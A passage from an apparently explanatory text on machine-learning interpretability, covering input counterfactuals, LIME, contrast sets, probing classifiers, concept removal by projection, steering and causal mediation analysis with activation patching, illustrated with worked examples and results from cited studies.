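| Sum of the separate changes (Manhattan distance) | (1.5, 1) | Only x1 |
| The same sum, with changes in x2 counted at a tenth because x2 varies ten times as much between applicants | (1, 2) | Only x2 |
| Only x2 may change | (1, 2) | Only x2 |

Every row is true of the model. The rows differ because of our choices about what counts as close and which inputs can vary. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with a rule like the third, which scales the change in each input by how much that input typically varies and tends to change only a few inputs.

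They show how much this matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. For each student, they searched for input changes that would make the prediction equal the average. For a student with a GPA of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the search using squared straight-line distance returned a GPA of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an impossible drop in GPA counts as a modest change under this measure. After they rescaled the inputs, the search returned a GPA of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

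In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. For example, only x1 changes in the second row of the table, although x2 also affects the score.

Changing more of the input than necessary is also misleading. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an applicant who is refused a loan and two altered applications that would both be approved. The two are identical except that one also changes the applicant's gender. If the applicant sees only that one, gender looks like a cause of the refusal even though it made no difference.

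### Removing parts of the input

Some input experiments remove part of the input and measure how much the output changes, without searching for the decision boundary. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a form of this called occlusion, sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording an image classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

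They also recorded activity inside the network, and the strongest feature didn't always respond to the part of the image that most affected the output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the upper layers responded to the text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove many combinations of parts and fit a simple model to the results. Their method is called LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations:

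1. Describe the input as a list of parts, such as words or patches of an image, each either present or absent.
2. Delete parts at random to make many variants, and run the model on each.
3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight fades.
4. Fit a linear model g, limited to a few parts, that minimises the weighted sum of (f − g)² over the variants.

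The linear model is a local surrogate, meaning that it approximates the original model only near this input. Its coefficients show which parts of the input raised or lowered the output.

To test whether LIME's explanations help people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing the explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

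A straight-line fit can be poor if the model is very nonlinear even close to the input, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the surrogate introduces its own uncertainties. Deletion also limits what we can learn. In the loan example, if "absent" means a value of 0, the four combinations of present and absent inputs score −1, −2, −3 and −4. A linear fit to these scores recovers the correct weights, 2 and 1. But all four are refusals, so a fit to the yes-or-no decisions would give both inputs a weight of zero. Because no deletion crosses the decision boundary here, deleting inputs can't show the applicant what to add to get the loan.

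### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in meaning and in a single sound, such as "pat" and "bat". AI researchers borrowed the idea for test inputs that differ in one respect, such as "the boy" and "the boys". Gardner and colleagues extended the pair to a contrast set, a group of inputs clustered around one test item.

For ten language datasets, experts made small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changed. One item pairs some photographs with the true statement that two chow dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false. An edit like this crosses the true boundary, where the correct answer changes, to test whether the model's boundary is in the same place. The experts wrote the edits without consulting a model, so that the test wouldn't be tailored to one model's mistakes.

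Gardner and colleagues then tested a model at or near the state of the art on each dataset. Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original.

| Task | Score on original test | Score on edited items | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews: positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
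| Questions that need arithmetic on a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited items weren't much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

The last row of the table comes from a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks", but if it is replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser almost never switched its choice when the phrase changed, so it seems to have relied on the words up to "with". Changing the input was enough to produce this fairly specific finding about what the model uses, without access to its internals.

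Gardner and colleagues point out that failing such a test proves the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place, but passing it doesn't prove the boundary is correct, because nobody can check every nearby input.

### Training on the edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used similar edits as training data. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. They trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, the 1,707 rewritten ones, or both.

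A simple linear classifier trained on the original reviews got 80% of original test reviews right but only 51% of rewritten ones, about the same as guessing. Doubling the number of original training reviews raised accuracy on the rewritten ones only to 54%. Training on originals and rewrites together raised accuracy to 84% on the originals and 87% on the rewrites. BERT, a larger language model already trained on a great deal of other text, got 87% and 82% when trained on the original reviews alone, and 89% and 95% with the combined data.

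The classifiers trained on one kind of review had learned to rely on words such as "romantic" and "horror", because romances in the data tended to get good reviews and horror films bad ones. Workers rarely changed these words, since a horror film can be good. In the combined data, the same word therefore appears in both a positive and a negative version of a review, so it no longer predicts the label.

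The smallest edit isn't always the best for training, though. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make looser, more varied rewrites, which in some settings worked better as training data than careful human edits.

### What small changes reveal in recent models

The models in those studies are long obsolete, and current ones answer easy questions far more accurately. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 groups of four closely related questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but they passed only 86% of groups on average when they had to answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries.

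Unlike in a contrast set, a variant in their test need not change the correct answer. They kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The models' 86% is much higher, so their errors must be concentrated on particular questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception.

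*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a similar gap for paraphrases, which shouldn't change the answer. Models often answered one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly.

The opposite mistake is to keep the same answer when it should change. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models programming problems in which they had swapped a pivotal word, such as "min" for "max", and in later steps swapped further words. They ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problems. Only 54% of the programs failed, so nearly half still solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

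A program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem, so the share of correct responses may be lower still. However, the prompts kept the original function name, which could contradict the edited text. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral name, the median pass rate on the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. The models had evidently been relying partly on the name, and a human programmer might do the same.

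Gardner and colleagues thought that edits that cross the true boundary were hard to automate, because making them usually requires a model that can already do the task. Researchers now have such models. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a language model changes each multiple-choice question as little as possible so that a different option becomes the only correct one.

If a chatbot could accurately report what change to its input would have changed its answer, we wouldn't need to search for one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven language models could do this. The tasks had only two to four inputs, such as predicting from someone's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, so the researchers could run each model on every possible combination, map its actual boundary and find the true nearest counterfactual.

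When asked for a change that would flip their answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. To get a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to propose changes too small to cross the boundary. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Newer models have replaced all seven, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on these tasks, so we can't assume that the newer ones do better.

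### Counterfactual or adversarial example?

A change to an image too small for a person to see can make a classifier confidently give the wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The usual way to find one is to search for the closest input that the model puts in a different class, which is also the definition of an input counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such an alteration is "a counterfactual by a different name". Why, then, does a counterfactual seem to explain a decision, while an adversarial example seems to show only that the classifier is broken?

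Wachter and colleagues point to two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. Adversarial examples usually change many pixels slightly instead of changing a few inputs, and the resulting images may not be realistic, so they don't represent possible worlds. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Changing a single pixel often fools a classifier, and nobody finds that explanatory either. Adversarial images also still fool classifiers after someone prints them and photographs them with a cheap camera, so they are clearly possible.

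They attribute the difference to what the changed inputs mean to us. We understand income and can judge it as a reason for refusing a loan, but the redness of one pixel is not a reason for calling something a building. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so no improvement in the search could make the pixel change meaningful to us.

Freiesleben objects that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples aren't formally the same, because an adversarial example has to be *misclassified*. With a perfect image classifier, we could still find the smallest change that turns its answer from 3 to 9, but the changed image would really show a 9, so the answer would be correct. A change to an input that people understand can still be deceptive. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to have two more pets than they do.

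I think Freiesleben is right about the definition, but Browne and Swift's point still holds. Knowing the correct answer is enough to determine whether a changed input is misclassified, but the input explains something to us only if we can describe the change. An adversarial example accurately shows where the model's boundary lies, but not what the model is responding to.

Browne and Swift conclude that explanations for images would have to refer to the network's hidden layers, if those layers turn out to have meanings we can discover. They imagine a counterfactual about a component, in which a network labelled a picture "building" because a neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87.

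### Two networks that no input can tell apart

There is a more basic reason to look inside. Here are two networks that both compute the loan score from earlier, each with two hidden units:

- Network A: h1 = x1 and h2 = x1 + x2
- Network B: h1 = 2·x1 and h2 = x2

In both, the output is h1 + h2 − 4, which equals 2·x1 + x2 − 4 for every possible input. They therefore have the same boundary and the same nearest counterfactuals. Occlusion, LIME and contrast sets also give identical results for both, because these methods use nothing but inputs and outputs. Changing a hidden unit separates the networks at once:

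| Run on the input (1, 1) | Score of network A | Score of network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changed | −1 | −1 |
| h1 set to 0 | −2 | −3 |
| h2 set to 0 | −3 | −2 |

If the two networks always give the same decision, it doesn't matter to the applicant which one the bank uses. It does matter to an engineer who wants to stop the model from using x1 by editing its hidden units. Setting h1 to 0 is enough in network B, but in network A some of x1's influence also passes through h2. Internal workings also matter because nobody can test every input to a large model. Two models may match on all the inputs anyone has tried and differ on others, and examining their internal workings may be the only way to anticipate this.

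Input tests are still better for many purposes. They work on models whose weights are secret, as most of the strongest models' are, and they allow a fair comparison between models with very different designs. They only put the network in states it can reach on its own, which overwriting an activation doesn't guarantee. They also capture the total effect of an input change on the output, including effects through routes the researcher hasn't thought of. And they can show loan applicants what to change to get approved, which the activation of a hidden neuron can't.

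Component experiments also depend on input tests. Before patching activations between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre, a researcher has to check that swapping the landmark changes the model's answer.

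## Information a model encodes and information it uses

Many early studies of large language models read activations without changing them. Their main tool was the probing classifier, or probe, which researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To look for tense, for example, a researcher runs the network on thousands of sentences, records an activation vector for each, and labels each vector "past" or "present". The researcher then trains a probe to predict these labels from the vectors, without changing the network's weights. If the probe labels new vectors correctly, the network encodes tense, meaning that tense can be read from its activations.

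A probe's success at reading tense doesn't show that the network uses tense to do its task. In the three-unit example, a probe could read the subject's number perfectly from the idle unit h3, which has no effect on the output. A probe's accuracy is evidence only of association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder.

### Properties that are no help with the task

We set h3's weight to zero by hand, but training can also leave a network with information that doesn't help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this data, so it couldn't help a model choose an answer. They trained other models on the same number of pairs with mixed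 tenses. For one recurrent design, a probe read tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-only training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing would give 50%.

Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the models started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same for both kinds of training.

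Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. The letter's presence had nothing to do with the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Probes did worse on models with smaller activation vectors, which suggests that a network keeps more irrelevant information when it has room for it.

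### Units that respond to one kind of input

A single unit can also carry information that is easy to read. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly units in image classifiers prefer one class:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set units to zero and measured the damage to the network's performance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with little damage. In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

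The choice of output measure explains part of this. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and 23 on youth hostels. With 365 classes, a 23-point fall in one of them lowers the average by 0.06 points.

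Another part of the explanation is that several units may carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that this can make single-unit ablations misleading. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed groups of units from a similar classifier. They ranked the units by how much removing each one alone damaged the classifier's ability to tell ski resorts from other places. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four of the layer's 512 units lowered accuracy on this task from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance.

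So networks do rely on some selective units, but selectivity is a poor predictor of which ones. *Much Easier Said Than Done*, which also ablated groups of neurons, found only a weak relationship between the neurons that probes identify and those that ablation identifies.

### Correcting a network in mid-sentence

Mueller and colleagues date the first signs of the current wave of causal research to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to edit activations. One of their examples is Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, who used probes to correct an LSTM's errors in matching verbs to subjects. They had noticed that in sentences the network got wrong, the information about number was often already faulty at the subject, before any distracting noun appeared. They therefore intervened there:

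1. Run the network up to the subject and pause it.
2. Use probes to predict from its activations whether the verb should be singular or plural.
3. Compare the prediction with the correct answer, and move the activations slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Let the network process the rest of the sentence as usual.

For a standard logistic probe, step 3 amounts to this:

new h = h + 0.5·(t − p)·w

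Here h is the vector of activations, w is the vector of the probe's weights, p is the probability the probe assigns to "plural", and t is 1 if the correct answer is plural and 0 if it is singular. The edit moves the activations only along w, so it tests whether the rest of the network responds to the direction the probe uses.

The network evidently uses this information, since it preferred the correct verb in 85.4% of sentences with the correction and 78.1% without it. On nonsense sentences with the same grammar, the correction raised accuracy from 70.7% to 75.6%. Giulianelli and colleagues also found, on a small set of sentences, that the correction hardly changed how well the network predicted words in general.

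They didn't compare the edit with a random one of the same size. This matters less than it would in an ablation study, because a random disturbance is much more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it by seven points. However, the method requires the correct answer in advance, so the network couldn't reach the higher score by itself.

### Switching units on and off in image generators

An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Its later layers receive only the activations of earlier ones, so if a tree appears in the picture, those activations must already contain information about the tree. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore asked which units the generator uses to draw the tree.

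Each unit in these networks is a grid of activations covering the whole picture. The researchers first looked for units whose active regions overlapped with the trees in the finished pictures, as marked by a separate image-labelling program. This step only finds correlations. They then forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to a fixed high value, and compared the results:

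average causal effect = average amount of tree with the units on − average amount with them off

Their clearest control used 20 units, out of 512 in the layer, that were active where pictures had visible flaws. They generated pictures that strongly activated these units and measured the pictures' statistical distance from real photographs, where lower is better. Setting the 20 units to zero reduced the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while setting 20 random units to zero gave 43.17.

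In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues set 20 tree units to zero in a generator of church scenes. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and the generator filled the gaps with walls and windows. Turning on 20 door units added a door to a building, in a style that matched the building, but almost never added one to a tree or the sky. The effect of a unit therefore depends on the activity in the rest of the network.

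In images of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues could erase most people and curtains, but tables and chairs usually just shrank. They suspect that the generator has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. Alternatively, units outside the chosen 20 may also draw chairs.

### Removing a property by projection

In a language model, a property such as part of speech may be spread over many units, so researchers often look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. A linear probe with weights w scores a vector h by the dot product w·h: multiply each number in h by the matching number in w, and add up the results. To remove the direction w from h, subtract the part of h that lies along it:

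h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w))·w

If w = (2, 1) and h = (3, 4), then w·h = 6 + 4 = 10 and w·w = 4 + 1 = 5, so we subtract (10/5)·(2, 1) = (4, 2) from h and get h′ = (−1, 2). The probe's score for h′ is −2 + 2 = 0. Every h scores 0 after this procedure, so this probe can no longer distinguish the vectors.

A different probe might still succeed after the projection. In the three-unit network, the activations for a plural subject are (1, 1, 1). Suppose the first probe reads only h3, so that w = (0, 0, 1). Projection gives (1, 1, 0), and the output is still 4. A second probe, with w = (1, 1, 0), can still read number from h1 and h2. Removing that direction too gives (0, 0, 0), and the output falls to 0. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the first projection alone that the network doesn't use number.

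For this reason, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeat the removal in *Amnesic Probing*, using a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear probe, project out the directions it uses, train another probe on what remains, and continue until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94%, which was high because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

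| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
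| Grammatical relation (subject, object and so on) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The random removals are needed for comparison because deleting hundreds of directions is likely to do damage whatever they encode. Removing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction far more than removing random directions. In some sentences, it made BERT predict "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Phrase boundaries were also easy to read from BERT, but removing them slightly improved word prediction, so BERT apparently did not use them at that layer.

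That result holds only for the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and tried removing information about phrase boundaries at earlier layers, accuracy fell most when they removed it from the middle layers.

They also say that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but the evidence is weak. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as harmful. With the word hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal. By their own rule, if a random removal does as much damage, there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

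### Pushing a property to its opposite value

Deleting a property can show that a model depends on it, but not whether the model uses it in the right way. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method called AlterRep that reverses the property instead. It splits the vector into the part that probes can read, h_R, and the remainder, h_N. To reverse the property, it flips the first part and leaves the second alone:

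h = h_N + h_R becomes h_N − α·h_R

In the example above, h_R = (4, 2) and h_N = (−1, 2). With α = 1, the altered vector is (−5, 0), and the probe's score changes from 10 to −10. The researchers used eight directions and α = 4, which moves the vector farther.

Researchers tested BERT on sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The gap needs "is", because the skater is happy and "the officers love" is a relative clause. If BERT wrongly treated the gap as part of that clause, it should favour "are", to match "officers". To test this, they trained probes to tell whether a word was inside a relative clause, then altered the vector at the gap so that the probes would classify the gap as inside one.

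Altering layer 7 raised the average probability of the wrong verb, which was 8% beforehand, by up to 14 percentage points. Pushing the vector the other way reduced errors, as expected, but by at most 2 points, since there were few errors to correct. Among sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the reduction was up to 16 points.

Several checks support the grammatical explanation:

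- Altering random sets of eight directions didn't produce the predicted pattern.
- The alteration made no significant difference in sentences without a relative clause, or where both nouns had the same number.
- The sentences used to train the probes were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the probes were unlikely to pick up verb number by accident.

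Probes could accurately read the clause boundary from all 12 of BERT's layers, but altering this encoding had the predicted effects only in layers 5 to 8. BERT therefore seems to have used the boundary mainly in its middle layers.

### When removal takes too much or too little

Both projection methods assume that a probe for a property uses only that property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this assumption can fail even when a probe could predict the property perfectly without using anything else. They consider probes trained to separate two groups with the widest possible margin. If another feature is correlated with the property among the cases closest to the boundary, using that feature as well widens the margin, so the trained probe relies on both.

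Suppose a vector's first number encodes a person's profession and its second encodes their gender. A classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first number and ignores gender completely. Because the two are correlated in the training data, the gender probe has weights (1, 1) instead of the ideal (0, 1). We now "remove gender" from two people with the same profession:

| | Before | After | Predicted profession |
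| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | Changes |
| Second person | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | Stays the same |

The classifier never used gender, yet after the projection its prediction changes for one of the two people, and it now treats them differently because of their genders. A researcher who saw accuracy fall might conclude that the classifier had relied on gender. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to amnesic probing. In their experiments, applying the procedure to a classifier that didn't use a property either lowered the classifier's accuracy or made it start using the property.

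Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. After removing part of speech, they supplied it again as a separate input and retrained the final stage of the model. Accuracy recovered to 97.3%, above the original 94.1%, though the extra input and training add three or four points even without any removal. So the model could make up for whatever else the projection had removed once it was given the part of speech. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, which suggests that removing them also removed a good deal of other information.

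Comparing against random directions doesn't answer the objection, because a random direction is unlikely to line up with the correlated feature. AlterRep provides stronger evidence because it predicts which errors will increase, in which sentences, and that pushing the opposite way will reduce them. General damage wouldn't produce that pattern, but changing a feature that always accompanies clause boundaries could.

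Removal can also be incomplete, which can make a model seem not to use a property that it does use. Linear projection removes only what a linear probe can read, but later layers are nonlinear and may still use what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had presumably recomputed it, perhaps from the identity of the word. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise more caution about negative results than positive ones. Kumar and colleagues' proof shows that positive results from removal also need caution, especially if the property is correlated with the task.

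### Steering along a readable direction

Researchers now often test a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Joshi and colleagues (2026) cite work in which steering makes a model refuse requests, but also work in which steering along the direction of a highly accurate linear probe doesn't reliably change behaviour. Both examples date from 2024, so they concern models that developers have since replaced.

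A direction can be useful for reading information from a model but useless for steering its output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum y = v·h. Adding α·w to h, where w is the probe's direction, changes y by α·(v·w). For a given α, the change depends on how much w overlaps with v, not on the probe's accuracy. In the three-unit network, v = (3, 1, 0). The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally good for reading the subject's number, but steering along the first changes y by 3α and steering along the second does nothing. In a deep network, the later layers are nonlinear, so the same change to h may also work on one prompt and fail on another.

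The data can make it impossible to find the right direction. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. Even a method with mathematical guarantees can't recover either one separately from such texts, and steering along the direction it finds may change both. To separate them, a researcher needs texts that differ in sentiment but not in topic.

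## Measuring how much of an effect passes through one component

In the removal and steering experiments, the researcher chooses the size of the intervention. AlterRep, for example, multiplied the reversed part of each vector by 4, and another multiplier would have given a different effect. In causal mediation analysis, a method from epidemiology and statistics, a real change in the input determines the size of the intervention. The researcher switches the input, measures how much the output changes, and works out how much of that change passes through a given component.

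### Direct and indirect effects

A mediator is a variable that lies on a causal path between a cause and its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may also affect the disease, so aspirin is a mediator. The drug's total effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with the drug and without it. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the aspirin, and the direct effect is the part that doesn't.

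The total effect can hide separate effects that offset each other. Another of Pearl's examples is a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, so the pill indirectly lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects were equally strong, the pill's total effect on clots would be zero.

To define these effects exactly, let Y(input, mediator value) be the outcome for a given input when the mediator has a given value. Let M(drug) be the amount of aspirin a patient takes when on the drug, and M(no drug) the amount the same patient takes otherwise. Then:

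- Total effect = Y(drug, M(drug)) − Y(no drug, M(no drug))
- Direct effect = Y(drug, M(no drug)) − Y(no drug, M(no drug))
- Indirect effect = Y(no drug, M(drug)) − Y(no drug, M(no drug))

Pearl calls these direct and indirect effects "natural" because the mediator takes a value that this patient would have had under one treatment or the other. A "controlled" direct effect instead fixes the same dose of aspirin for everybody. Indirect effects have no controlled version, since holding variables constant can't block the direct path.

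The direct and indirect effects each involve a mixed case, such as a patient who gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. Ordinary treatment never produces this combination. To create it, a doctor would have to know how much aspirin this patient takes on the drug, but finding out requires giving them the drug, and then they are no longer untreated. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, can't separate the two effects without special assumptions.

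A network with fixed weights doesn't have this problem, because every run starts from the same state. To get the mixed case, we run the network once more on one input and insert the component's value from the other.

### Activation patching in three runs

Suppose we want to know how much a component contributes to a model's choice of "is" after "The manager". The counterfactual input is "The managers", which calls for "are", and we measure the output as the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".

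1. Run the clean input, "The manager", and record the output measure.
2. Run the counterfactual input, "The managers", and record the output measure and the component's activation.
3. Run "The manager" again, but replace the component's activation with the one from step 2. Let everything downstream recompute, and record the output measure.

The noising effect is the difference between the results of steps 1 and 3. To measure the denoising effect, the researcher instead saves the component's activation in step 1 and inserts it into a run on "The managers". The first two runs can be reused for every component, so measuring the noising effect of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes 146 runs per pair of prompts.

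With "cf" for the counterfactual input, the formulas are:

- Total effect = Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(cf, M(cf))
- Noising effect = Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(cf))
- Denoising effect = Y(cf, M(clean)) − Y(cf, M(cf))
- Direct effect = Y(clean, M(cf)) − Y(cf, M(cf))

The noising effect and the direct effect always add up to the total effect, because the mixed term Y(clean, M(cf)) cancels out. The direct effect covers every route from input to output that avoids the chosen component. The word "direct" can be confusing because, in a transformer, those routes may run through hundreds of other components.

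According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompt is a pair of random words.

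Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the neuron restores it, because the neuron's clean value already reflects both words. But a researcher who used only denoising would miss the head, because denoising it gives the neuron "Nobel" together with a random word, which doesn't restore the completion.

Papers use the name "natural indirect effect" for both quantities. Pearl's definition keeps the reference input and gives the mediator the value it would have under the other input. If the reference is the counterfactual input, this is the denoising effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, follow another convention, which goes back to Robins and Greenland. They call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect" and use "natural indirect effect" only for noising. They also show that the two measures can rank a model's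 attention heads quite differently. Anyone comparing two papers therefore has to check which input the model was processing when the researchers inserted the patch.

### When the effects add up

In the three-unit network, each unit copies the input x, and the output is y = 3·h1 + 1·h2 + 0·h3. The clean input is the plural subject (x = 1), which gives y = 4, and the counterfactual input is the singular subject (x = 0), which gives y = 0. The total effect is the difference between these outputs, 4.

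| Unit | Y(clean, M(cf)) | Noising effect | Y(cf, M(clean)) | Denoising effect | Direct effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| h2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| h3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each unit's noising effect equals its denoising effect, and the three units' effects add up to the total of 4. So h1 seems to carry three quarters of the effect.

This works only because y is a weighted sum and no unit feeds into another. A larger network may meet neither condition. Suppose one of Pearl's patients takes aspirin only when on the drug, and recovers only when taking both. If recovery is scored as 1, the total effect of the drug is 1. The direct effect, from the drug without aspirin, is 0, and so is the indirect effect, from aspirin without the drug. But taking aspirin away from the treated patient lowers the outcome from 1 to 0. The noising effect is therefore 1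 and the denoising effect is 0, a difference known as an interaction.

When components form a chain, their indirect effects can add up to more than the total effect, even if every function in the network is linear. For example, if the input affects the output only through one layer and then the next, each layer carries the whole effect, so their indirect effects add up to twice the total. If one component's indirect effect is 60% of the total, the indirect effects of the other components can therefore still add up to more than 40%.

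### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They studied five sizes of GPT-2 to find which neurons and attention heads carry gender bias from the input to the output. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with making causal interpretability widely popular.

For the neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". Their output measure is a ratio, with the pronoun that goes against the stereotype on top:

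y = p(he) / p(she)

After the nurse prompt, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. They then swapped the occupation for a word that states the opposite gender, so "nurse" became "man". The probabilities changed to 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set one neuron, at the position of that word, to the value it has when the word is "man". This is noising if we treat the nurse prompt as the clean input. They then computed the same kind of proportional change, which they call the natural indirect effect. It is positive because the patch raises the ratio.

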